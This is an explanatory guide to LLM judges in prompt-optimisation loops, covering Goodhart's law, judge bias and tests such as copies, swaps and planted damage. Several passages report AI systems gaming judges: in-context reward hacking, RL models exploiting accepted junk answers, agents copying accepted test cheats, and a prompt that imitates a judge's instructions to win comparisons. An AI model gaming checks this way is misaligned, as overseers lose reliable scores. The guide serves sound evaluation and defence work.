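| Qwen3-32B | 3.50 | 2.79 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 3.92 | 4.72 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.06 | 5.97 | 5.77 |

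For all four models, prompts developed with the lenient judge transferred better to the other judge than prompts developed with the strict one. For three of the four, the strict judge even scored them higher than the prompts developed with it.

Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the kind of feedback each judge gave. The strict judge criticised things that answers should not have included, and the prompts filled up with prohibitions and details from particular cases. One prompt listed sections of the criminal code for the model to avoid in a defamation case. The lenient judge mostly pointed out what was missing, which led to general advice, such as setting out the legal basis and then weighing the arguments on each side.

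The experiment suggests that the best judge for guiding a proposer may not be the best one for deciding what to keep. The support team could keep using its lenient judge to suggest improvements and use a stricter check to decide which prompts reach customers. The result doesn't show that leniency itself improves prompts. The two judges may differ in other ways, and the lenient one was only moderately generous, giving the original prompts average scores 1 to 6 points higher than the strict one did. All the scores also came from language models, so the prompts that transferred better may not have produced better legal answers.

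## How optimisation finds the judge's errors

A judge can be accurate enough to grade a batch of replies but not to guide an optimisation loop. When a company grades a batch once, nobody has adjusted the replies to suit the judge, so it overrates some only by chance. A loop keeps the candidates with the highest marks, some of which are better and some only overrated, and builds the next candidates on both.

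This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who described a version of the problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The amount of harm to a loop depends on the kind of errors the judge makes.

### When the errors are only noise

In the simplest case, a judge's score for a prompt is its true quality plus an error that has nothing to do with quality. Suppose both follow a normal distribution across candidates, with variances σ_q² for quality and σ_e² for error. If a candidate scores s points above average, its expected true advantage is

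s · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²).

When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. If the support loop's 2.6-point rise had come from picking one high scorer from a pool like this, about 1.3 points of it would be real.

The error in this formula is the amount by which the judge consistently overscores or underscores a prompt's replies, for example by adding half a point to every bulleted reply. More test cases would average out the chance error of a small development set, but they would not remove this consistent error.

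Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this formula and call the effect regressional Goodhart. It is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, because expected quality still rises whenever the score does. A team with such a judge would overestimate its progress but would still make progress.

In the formula, the fraction of the apparent gain that is real equals r², where r is the correlation between score and quality across the candidates. Picking the top scorer achieves a fraction r of the gain possible with a perfect judge. With a correlation of 0.47, about 22% of the apparent gain is real, and the loop gets 47% of the gain it would get with a perfect judge.

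A judge's overall correlation with reference labels can mislead a team that uses the judge to choose between replies to the same question. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with reference labels across 5,000 questions. When the judge picked the best of four replies to each question, it captured only 21% of the possible improvement over a random pick. Much of the overall correlation arose because some questions tend to get better replies than others. A judge's scores can reflect this difference, and so agree with the labels, even if the judge can't choose between two replies to the same question. Within a question, the correlation was only 0.27, and the judge's coarse scores left 67% of pairs tied.

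The simple formula predicts a capture rate of 27% from that lower correlation, not far from the 21% observed. In a test with two replies per question, asking the judge to compare the replies directly raised the capture rate from 21% to 61%.

A support team could make the same mistake by checking its judge against staff ratings on a mixed batch of messages. Good agreement might show only that the judge can distinguish simple delivery questions from angry complaints, whereas the loop needs a judge that can distinguish between two prompts' replies to the same messages.

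### When a few errors are very large

Selection becomes dangerous when the judge occasionally makes a huge error. Suppose the judge scores 99% of candidates exactly right but gives the other 1% a 5-point bonus for a flaw it wrongly counts as a strength. Suppose also that quality has a standard deviation of 1 point and is unrelated to the flaw.

Picking the best of 20 candidate prompts from this pool raises the score by about 2.4 points on average, of which 1.5 are real. Picking the best of 200 raises the score by about 5.1 points, but the real gain falls to 0.8. A set of 200 usually contains at least one flawed candidate, which almost always wins, however ordinary it is.

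This judge's fault affects one candidate in a hundred, so a one-off test could easily miss it. A test of 50 cases would include no affected candidates 61% of the time.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that a system can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no gain in true quality if the judge's errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. This can happen even with a penalty for moving away from the original system, a common safeguard in training. If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, optimising under the same penalty does raise true quality, and a weak enough penalty allows an arbitrarily large gain. The average size of a judge's errors is therefore a poor guide to whether optimising against its scores will improve quality.

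Large errors tend to occur on kinds of answers where nobody has checked the judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the example of a judge that has learned from ordinary answers that longer ones are better. This may be true within the usual range of lengths, but an optimiser will push past that range, where extra length still raises the score but no longer improves the answer. They call this extremal Goodhart. If length never helped and only tended to accompany informative answers, selecting for length would add words without information from the start, which they call causal Goodhart.

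A loop that has found such a flaw could produce a log like the support loop's. Easy improvements run out, but adding a little more of something the judge overrates can keep raising the marks in small, regular steps until they approach 10.

### How far optimisation can go

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the point at which optimisation starts to do harm. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large model, the "gold" judge, instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller judges on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small judge and tracked how the gold judge scored the results.

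They used two methods. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To measure how far each method had moved the system, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over answers from the optimised system, of the logarithm of how much more likely that system is than the original to give the answer. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold judge's score rose by

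d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β depend on the small judge. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly the judge's errors offset that improvement.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). At twice that distance, the gain is zero. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly with n, so the gain can take many more answers to disappear than to peak. If quality peaked when choosing among 20 answers, the gain would disappear at about 9,700. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks where log d = α/β − 1.

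The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then found that it still held at n = 60,000. Larger judges had smaller values of β, so they withstood more optimisation.

These laws are now four years old, and they can't be used to set a safe number of rounds. In the experiment, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in quality, so the two methods can't share a limit. Neither method's limit can be assumed to apply to a loop that rewrites prompts, which is a third method. The gold judge was also a model, so the experiment didn't measure any difference between that model and people.

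Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to the question in September 2026 and asked how the limit depends on the judge's training data. If a judge has learned from M comparisons and the optimised system may move a KL divergence of K from the original, they find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Further optimisation helps while K is small. Once K passes roughly log M, the judge provides no more information, and further optimisation mostly risks exploiting its errors. The earlier laws took the judge's constants as given, but the new one ties the stopping point to how much the judge has learned about people's preferences.

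More data raise that limit very slowly. Aouad and colleagues increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. By the formula alone, this 500-fold increase would allow a gain only 40% larger. In their experiments, which used a gold judge of 70 billion parameters and learned judges of 0.6 to 4 billion, the best gain followed √log M closely. The data clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M. However, log M fitted almost as well as √log M for the smallest judge, so the exact form is less certain than the finding that growth is slow.

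The support company's judge is a general model with written instructions, so it has no M the team could look up. The argument still applies in outline, because the judge contains limited information about what this company's customers need. After a loop has used that information, more rounds can't extract more.

### Loops that change only text

This can happen without retraining any model. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports it in a conversation between two copies of the same model. One copy revised a college application essay, and the other graded it from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested changes. The experiment started with 23 essays by real applicants and put each through five revisions. Three people graded every version, and no grader saw two versions of the same essay from one run.

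With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores rose while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last revision. The human scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, they levelled off after one revision or declined. GPT-4 also gave inflated scores as the judge, but the human scores for its later essays rose too, so the gap between the two sets of scores was smaller.

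Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking because it arises from the text in the models' context and leaves their parameters unchanged. They varied how many earlier rounds the GPT-3.5 author and judge could each see. When both saw the same history, even a single round, the judge's scores diverged from the human ones. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant.

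Their explanation is that two copies of a model with the same history misread the rubric in the same way. In support of this, a copy of the judge that saw each essay without any history gave scores close to the human ones. The essay loop's judge had become too generous during the conversation, so a test of the same model on isolated essays would have missed the problem. Both models are old. The support judge also sees one reply at a time, which should protect it from this particular effect.

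Newer models can fail in a simpler way, by giving the loop too little information to guide its revisions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (Kim, July 2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned pictures of tables into web-page code. The same model then scored the result from 0 to 100 and listed errors, without access to a correct version, and the loop produced seven revisions. A program compared each attempt with the correct version and rated how close it was on a scale from 0 to 1.

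On 476 tables from company reports, average accuracy fell from 0.792 to 0.772. The revisions made 42% of the tables worse and 24% better. On 272 tables from other documents, average accuracy barely changed, although accuracy on individual tables rose or fell considerably.

The eight attempts often included better versions, but the judge could not pick them out. It gave equal scores to 49% of the pairs of differing attempts in the first collection and 38% in the second. On the company reports, keeping the first attempt beat every method of choosing by judge score, including those that used GPT and Claude models as judges. On the other documents, choosing by the original judge's score recovered 20 to 28% of the possible gain. Kim also tried replacing the accepted version only when a later one scored higher by a set margin. For the company reports, the margins that avoided harm were so large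 that no revision met them.

Some of the damage came from a preference the writer and the judge shared. In one table, the first attempt correctly placed a section label in an ordinary cell. The judge marked this as an error, and the model turned the label into a heading across the full width, which looked tidier but was wrong. Accuracy also fell without such feedback. On 99 tables, a loop given only a general instruction to improve lost as much accuracy as the one given the judge's comments. The amount of harm is uncertain, because the average loss was much smaller or absent in later reruns. There is stronger evidence that the judge fails to choose well, since Kim found this across several models and scoring methods.

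Kim's result is about weak judging and doesn't require the model to have learned what the judge likes. Wahi found a loop that did learn this. An agent reviewed contract clauses and explained its findings, and a judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain standard terms heavily. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

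The old pass rate may have been too low. In another of Wahi's cases, a judge failed a correct explanation because it lacked one standard phrase, so the preamble may have helped some explanations pass that deserved to. That would make the new score fairer without making the agent any better. Both percentages rest on a few verdicts because the suites were small. Still, a loop that tracked only the score would have recorded this as one of its best rounds.

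A proposer can also learn from rejections what the judge will accept. In Wahi's system, a second model reviewed each proposed edit, and the optimiser could revise a rejected edit up to three times with the earlier objections in memory. Wahi warns that an edit accepted on the third attempt may have improved, or may only have been tailored to the reviewer.

### Which flaw the loop finds first

A judge usually has several weaknesses, and a team with limited time needs to know which one matters. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) show that the flaw the judge accepts most often is frequently the wrong one to focus on, because an optimisation loop can exploit a flaw only if the system produces it.

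They define a flaw's exposure as

exposure = (how often the system produces the flaw) × (how often the judge accepts it).

Lyu and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The judge saw the correct answer and decided whether the model's answer matched it. Earlier research had found 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept, including a stray symbol or a bare claim to be correct. Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted each kind and how often the model produced it.

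The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. Either factor of exposure was a worse predictor on its own: the judge's acceptance rate predicted the right flaw in 6 of the 12 runs, and the model's rate of producing flaws did so in 2. In six further runs with only two flaws each, the researchers chose pairs for which exposure and one of its factors gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct every time.

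Overall accuracy did not help in choosing a safe judge. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the model it was derived from, also used as a judge, was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the model in training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one run. The more accurate judge happened to accept a stray bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

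All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where the vulnerable judges initially accepted only about a fifth of answers. This training method rewards an answer for scoring higher than other answers to the same problem, so a worthless answer that the judge accepts gets a larger reward when honest attempts mostly fail.

Blocking the judge's most obvious weakness did not always help. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the flaw the judge accepted most often, but the model had been exploiting a different flaw and continued to do so. When they blocked that flaw instead, the model found another after a delay of 10 to 20 training steps out of 300. Exposure predicts only which flaw the model exploits first. In several runs, the model later switched to a second flaw that the judge accepted more often.

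On its own, the small model produced the 14 kinds of answer only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so the researchers had to make exploitation likely by adding examples of these answers to its earlier training. They also knew what to look for, whereas a stronger model might find a flaw that nobody has listed.

The same reasoning applies to a loop that rewrites prompts, where a single acceptance is enough to put a flaw into the incumbent. Suppose the support judge always accepts a certain flaw, but only one candidate in 1,000 contains it. The chance that it gets in during 60 rounds is 6%. If the judge accepts another flaw only half the time, but one candidate in 20 contains it, the chance is 78%. An audit therefore has to list the judge's weaknesses, and the team also has to read what its proposer writes and count how often each weakness comes up.

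### When an accepted cheat becomes an example

How often a system produces a flaw can change during a run, because many proposers read the record of earlier attempts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how such a record affects AI agents in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems from *ImpossibleBench* in which one test demanded a wrong answer, so they could pass every test only by cheating. Their instructions forbade them to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to report a task they could not complete.

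Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams, their instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's work. Once the shared record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

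One accepted cheat had most of the effect in each of the three models that Vaid compared.

| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read every submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, and 34% of the agents who then read it cheated anyway. In another experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

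Vaid offers two explanations, and the results fit both. An accepted cheat signals that the system permits cheating, which would explain why the label matters. A cheat also gives the agent working code, which would explain why agents copy cheats that a reviewer has rejected.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. The difference was much smaller when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes (39% compared with 32%).

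Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, without any labels, and one agent in each network cheated on purpose. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the others grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

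Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and all 84 of its agents that saw an accepted cheat reported the faulty test. Every task was a programming problem that no agent could pass without cheating, which may have made cheating unusually likely.

None of these agents was rewriting prompts, but a proposer that reads its own history is in a similar position. If the support loop once accepts a prompt that promises refunds too freely, the log will show that prompt with a high mark, and the proposer has good reason to write more like it. The first acceptance raises what Lyu and colleagues call the flaw's exposure for every later round. The proposer may not be breaking any rule, since its instructions usually don't forbid seeking high marks from the judge.

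### Why an earlier validation expires

A test of the judge is therefore reliable only for replies like the ones tested. Suppose the support team checks its judge before the first round, using replies from the original prompt. The judge correctly assesses 95% of ordinary replies but only 10% of replies that make an overconfident promise. Such promises appear in 1% of the original replies, so the judge's overall accuracy is 94%. Because the judge gives these promises high marks, the loop selects for them, and by the sixtieth candidate they appear in 40% of replies. The judge's accuracy is now 61%, although its instructions and parameters have not changed. The 94% figure is still correct for the original mix of replies, but the assistant no longer produces that mix.

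In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, Dietz makes this argument about search systems and the assistants built on them. Researchers validate a judge by comparing its rankings of existing systems with human rankings. Developers then build similar judges into their new systems, for example to choose which documents to show. At first, people prefer the results. But the new systems increasingly produce whatever the judge scores highly, and the judge loses its ability to rank them. Dietz concludes that a judge's agreement with people holds only for the kind of system it was measured on, and that each evaluation cycle needs new human judgments of current systems.

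Tuning the judge can produce a result that stops holding even sooner. Wahi's team adjusted a judge's instructions until it matched the reference ratings exactly on 80% of a 15-item subset, but on the full set of 54 items the same judge matched only 52%. The tuning had fitted the judge to the subset, much as an optimisation loop fits a prompt to the judge.

Keeping the judge fixed did not solve the problem in a very small experiment reported in *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026). Sarr trained a small network to write sequences of four symbols, with a second network as judge. Only 4,096 sequences were possible, so Sarr could calculate the true quality of the output exactly. When the judge kept learning from the writer's output, true quality mostly stopped improving after the first round, while the judge's score kept rising. The judge's correlation with true quality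 ended at 0.45. A frozen judge kept its correlation of 0.72, but final quality was almost the same, at 1.61 compared with 1.59 for the learning judge. Updating the judge once for every ten updates of the writer raised final quality to 1.91. The experiment had only five runs and used no language model, so it shows that the pattern can occur but gives little evidence of how often it does.

A judge's validation can also go out of date without any optimisation. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) use "judge drift" to mean the loss of agreement with human standards as users and their requests change. A judge that graded support replies well in spring may have to grade replies about a new product and refund policy in autumn. An optimisation loop can cause a similar shift in one night, so the team needs to test its judge on replies from the prompt it is about to adopt.

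## Testing the judge without human labels

A team can test its judge without having people grade replies by building cases whose right answer it already knows. For example, two copies of the same prompt can't differ in quality, a prompt that has lost its refund rule is worse than the original, and an empty reply doesn't help a customer. The team should run these cases through the whole loop, with the same harness, development set and acceptance rule as a real run, because the surrounding code may misread the verdicts of a good judge.

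### Two copies of the same prompt

The simplest test is to submit the incumbent as its own candidate. The assistant answers the development messages twice with the same prompt, the judge marks both sets of replies, and the loop accepts or rejects the candidate as usual. With a sound judge, the candidate wins about half the rounds, or slightly fewer if the rule counts ties as losses. A much higher rate means that something other than quality favours the candidate, such as its position, its label or the code.

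Ten rounds are enough to check the support loop. Luck alone would give the candidate nine or more wins about 1% of the time, while a loop that accepts 97% of everything would almost always reach nine. The team needs more data to detect a milder bias, such as verdicts on about 200 messages to detect reliably that the candidate wins 60% of individual messages instead of 50%.

The two sets of replies should be written separately, because a judge can easily recognise a reply pasted in twice. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the language-model judges always declared a tie between identical answers but could still prefer an answer padded with a repetitive list.

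A judge that compares replies should also be free to answer "tie". *BayesJudge* (2026) explains what a forced choice hides. Let p be the share of messages on which the first reply really is better, t the share of true ties, and a the chance that the judge gives a tie to the first reply. The first reply then wins a share of

p + a·t,

and many combinations of p and t produce the same total. If the two replies are equally good on every message, p is 0 and t is 1, so the share is simply a. The test then measures what the judge does when it has no reason to choose.

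### Swapping places and labels

If the copies don't split evenly, two swaps can help find the reason. The first applies to judges that compare replies, and it shows each pair in both orders. Then

position bias = |P(first wins) − 0.5|,

where P(first wins) is the share of verdicts that go to whichever reply came first. Each reply takes first place once, so a judge that ignores position has a bias of zero, however much better one of the replies is.

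Suppose the candidate wins 80% of messages when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The reply in first place wins 80% of the time in one order and 40% in the other, or 60% overall, which is a position bias of 0.10. The candidate's win rate over both orders is 70%. A harness that always put the candidate first would have reported 80%, and more data in that order could not have separated the judge's preference for the reply from its preference for the position.

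When the judge compares 100 pairs in both orders, chance moves P(first wins) by at most about 0.07, so the test can detect biases larger than that. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare answers to 29 questions. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the first answer won the majority of repeated trials on 21 questions, a bias of 0.22. With GPT-4.1-mini, it won on 17, which could easily be chance.

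A judge with low position bias can still give inconsistent verdicts. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) tested a small Qwen model as a judge in four languages. Its position bias in Swahili was only about 0.04, but it gave the same verdict in both orders for 48% of pairs. If a judge favors the first position on some pairs and the second on others, those preferences cancel out in the average, as random verdicts do. The team should therefore also count how many verdicts change when the order is reversed. Yang and colleagues found that reversing the order changed 32% of verdicts by the smallest Qwen3 model and 12 to 15% of those by MiniMax models.

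The code that records a judge's verdicts can create the appearance of position bias. When Yang and colleagues had pairs of judges debate, their program recorded an unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. A judge with many unreadable verdicts would appear to prefer whichever answer was labeled A.

The second swap exchanges only the labels "current" and "new". A sound judge gives the same verdicts after the swap. *The Judge Who Never Admits* applied this test to 100 pairs of creative texts, labelled as old or new, and the swap moved the judges' choices by 9 to 71 percentage points, depending on the model. A test with 100 pairs can detect a shift of roughly 15 points. On factual questions, two of the six judges often mentioned the date in their explanations, but their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points.

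The support judge receives one reply at a time, so there is no order to swap. The team can still swap any version labels in the judge's instructions, and can swap the roles in the code so that the harness treats the incumbent as the candidate.

### The original prompt as a candidate

The reversal test extends the role swap by submitting the loop's original prompt as a candidate to replace the latest one. The judge preferred the newer version in nearly every round, so it should reject the original. If it accepts the original, it contradicts its earlier choices, and the loop is rewarding whichever prompt is presented as new.

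The two versions need to be far apart. If each acceptance really gained 0.045 points, a support prompt would beat its immediate predecessor only about 55% of the time, as calculated earlier. After 20 acceptances, the gap would be 0.9 points, and the older prompt would win by luck less than 1% of the time. One round comparing the original prompt with the latest is therefore decisive, and four more rounds comparing other early prompts with late ones guard against a fluke.

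The original's new average score should also be close to the 6.1 the judge gave it at the start of the run. If the original now scores 8.3 and the current version scores 8.7, a change in the judge or the harness has raised the scores and accounts for most of the apparent improvement.

### Damage on purpose

Programmers have checked their test suites since the 1970s by planting known bugs and counting how many the tests catch. The same method works on a judge. The team damages a good prompt in a known way and submits the damaged version as a candidate against the original.

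The damage should vary in severity. For the support prompt, one series could delete one rule, then three, then half of them. Another could insert false claims, ranging from a refund period one day too long to one with no limit. A third could cut off the last 10%, 30% or 60% of the text. The team then plots the share of candidates that the loop rejects against the severity of the damage. With a sound judge, the curve starts near the rate for identical copies, about 50%, and climbs towards 100%. A flat curve means that the judge either doesn't detect that kind of damage or doesn't penalize it.

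Harmless edits are a good starting point for the curve. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers in ways that should not affect their marks. On two of three sets of written answers, the judges did worst when the edit changed only blank lines, spaces or indentation. If spacing affects a judge's verdicts, some of the apparent effect of damage may come from layout.

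The undamaged version matters because a judge that rejects everything would also reject every damaged version. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated customer-support desk where a script handled each case correctly. A program then planted one fault in a copy of each case, such as skipping the eligibility check, refunding the wrong amount or adding an invented promise to the reply. Mohammadi measured "paired discrimination", the share of faulty cases a judge flagged minus the share of their undamaged versions it flagged.

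| Judge | Faulty cases flagged | Correct cases flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, shown the request and final reply | 61% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Same model, shown every step and told to check each one | 86% | 0% | +0.83 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, shown every step and told to check each one | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The smaller model flagged the most faults because it flagged 397 of the 400 cases, so its verdicts contained no information about which were faulty. For a judge of individual replies, paired discrimination equals TPR + TNR − 1 when the two rates come from matched pairs. The table's last column differs from a simple subtraction because it compares each fault with its own correct version, and some kinds of case drew many more flags than others.

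A fault must also change what the judge sees. Four of Mohammadi's six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged, so the judge that saw only the request and reply could not detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching correct cases just as often. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) also corrects for flags on correct cases when it tests judges of AI agents that work with medical records. The support team should therefore compare the replies with and without the fault before blaming the judge for missing it. For example, deleting the refund rule may not change any replies if no test message asks for a refund.

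Thirty different faults are enough to expose a very lenient judge. A judge that rejects a fraction TNR of such faults misses all 30 with probability (1 − TNR)^30, which is 5% when TNR is 9.5%. So, with 95% confidence, the judge's TNR for such faults is below about 10% if it rejects none of the 30, and above about 90% if it rejects all of them. Rejecting none of ten faults would only show that TNR was below 26%, and rejecting 15 of 30 would leave a range from 31% to 69%.

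The baseline is different for whole prompts. A judge that couldn't detect the damage would score both versions about equally, so the loop would reject roughly 15 of the 30 damaged prompts by chance. Accepting all 30 would mean that something was favoring the candidates.

The 30 faults must also differ from one another, because repeating one sentence 30 times would measure only how the judge handles that sentence. Mohammadi's 50 invented promises used only four different sentences. The judge that checked every step caught an apology that offered a voucher all 8 times, but it caught the other three sentences only once in 42 cases. It approved a reply that ended "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the case mentioned a subscription.

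Someone should check that the planted faults are real. Dev and colleagues used a language model to insert violations into records of agents at work, and a reviewer had to correct 14 of the 16 records. Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, then caught 11 of the 16 violations and three other judges caught 14 each, but 16 cases are too few to rank the judges.

A judge that compares replies might also pass by spotting the edit. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *RankJudge* that when a planted error is the only difference between two texts, a judge can find it without assessing the rest. They generated the good and flawed conversations separately and gave a judge credit only if it picked the better conversation and identified both the flawed turn and the type of flaw. In the support loop, letting the assistant write new replies under the damaged prompt gives much the same protection.

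### Submissions with nothing in them

An empty reply, a single punctuation mark and a sentence that ignores the customer are the most severely damaged replies, with nothing in them to grade. The judge should fail them for every customer message. As with the canary cases described earlier, any pass needs an explanation.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and outperformed an agent built on GPT-4o. In the tasks it passed, the customer asked for something the rules forbade, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader checked only that the database had not changed. In WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, a language-model judge accepted empty replies to tasks that had no answer. By contrast,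 a do-nothing agent passed 0 of 397 tasks in the benchmark *MultiVerse* (2026).

The harness alone can cause such passes. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that read a book chapter, stopped, and submitted an empty summary. The harness's own check marked the summary invalid, but the harness still gave it a perfect score.

Judges can also accept answers with no content. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o accepted answers made only of punctuation up to 35% of the time, and two large open models accepted the words "Thought process:" on 60 to 90% of problems. Lyu and colleagues more recently tested seven judges with worthless answers, and the results varied widely. One small model built for checking answers accepted "Thought process:" on 61% of problems. Another judge, xVerify, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of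 problems, and Qwen3.6-35B, a newer general model, accepted essentially only one string.

Acceptance also depended on the exact wording. The rate for one string could differ by as much as 67 percentage points from the average for similar strings. The support team should therefore test several worthless replies, for example five different ones on each of its 36 messages. If the judge rejects one of these replies on all 36 messages, it accepts that reply at most 8% of the time, with 95% confidence.

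A judge's resistance depends heavily on the attack, so one that rejects simple strings may still accept an elaborate one. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested this by submitting the same text in answer to every question on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compared answers. Plain appeals such as "Pick me!" won less than 1% of comparisons. A text that imitated the layout of the judge's instructions, to confuse it about which answers it was comparing, reached a win rate of 86.5% after a correction for length. A prompt-writing loop is unlikely to produce that text by accident.

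### Marking the same replies again

Repeated marking measures how much a judge varies when its input stays the same. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times and calculated the flip rate, the share of verdicts that differed from the most common one. The average was 13.6%, but flip rates varied widely between questions. The median was 4 to 6%, while 28% of questions had flip rates above 20%. On a question with a 20% flip rate and no ties, two runs disagree about a third of the time.

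The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, which makes flips more likely. When the same judges scored the answers separately on a ten-point scale, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Lowering the models' randomness setting to zero reduced the flips but did not remove them. A majority vote needed 11 runs on average to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability, and 15 runs on the least stable questions.

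A judge that marks each reply separately needs fewer repeats. If the support judge marks the same 36 stored replies twice, you can estimate its noise to within about 30% from the differences between the two sets of marks. If it marks newly written replies instead, the differences also include variation in the assistant's writing. Such noise can't explain the 58 acceptances, but it makes the other tests less sensitive, so they need more trials.

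Repeated runs on one day can miss changes in the judge's marking over a longer period. Mohammadi ran the judge that saw only the reply in August and again in October, after updating the software that ran the model. The model and the cases were the same, but the judge's flag rates on the four kinds of fault that did not change the reply fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. To check for such changes, the support team can keep a fixed set of stored replies and have the judge mark them at the start and end of every run.

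### Reading the pattern of failures

The results together often identify the cause of a high acceptance rate, though no single result does. The table shows what to expect from a loop that compares replies if one cause explains its whole run. The copies in the table are replies written separately from the same prompt.

| Cause | Copies of one prompt | Copies, places swapped | Copies, labels swapped | Original against latest | Damaged prompts |
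|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (sound judge) | Even split | Even split | Even split | Original loses | Lose more often as damage grows |
| Code that credits the candidate | Candidate wins | Candidate wins | Candidate wins | Original wins | Win, even with empty replies |
| Position bias | Candidate wins | Incumbent wins | Candidate wins | Original wins | Win unless damage is severe |
| Preference for novelty | Candidate wins | Candidate wins | Incumbent wins | Original wins | Win unless damage is severe |
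| General leniency | Even split | Even split | Even split | Original loses | Win about half the time unless damage is severe |

When a judge chooses between two copies, general leniency produces an even split because it helps both equally. A lenient judge that answers yes or no on each change would instead approve copies, the original, and damaged prompts, whatever their labels.

The team can confirm a fault in the code by replacing the judge with a few lines of code that always favour the incumbent, and then with code that returns unreadable text. The loop should accept nothing in either case. The test is deterministic, so one round of each is enough. It won't catch faults that affect both versions equally, such as a default mark of 10 for every unreadable verdict. Empty replies are more likely to expose those.

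Suppose the support team runs all these tests. When they replace the real judge, the loop accepts nothing. Copies of the latest prompt win 6 rounds out of 10. The original scores 6.2 and loses, and empty replies get the lowest mark. These results rule out a harness that always credits the candidate, a preference for novelty and a drifting judge. But of 30 prompts with a missing or false rule, 14 win, about as many as would win with the rules intact, so the judge either doesn't detect the damage or doesn't penalize it.

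Leniency alone doesn't explain the 58 acceptances, because the damaged prompts won only half the time. The proposer must also have been adding something that makes the judge more likely to accept a prompt. The team can look for it in the accepted edits and add it to the damaged prompts. If an instruction to apologise warmly raises the number of winners from 14 to 28 out of 30, a warmer tone is enough to make this judge accept a prompt with a broken rule. The loop could have accepted many prompts that were friendlier and less accurate.

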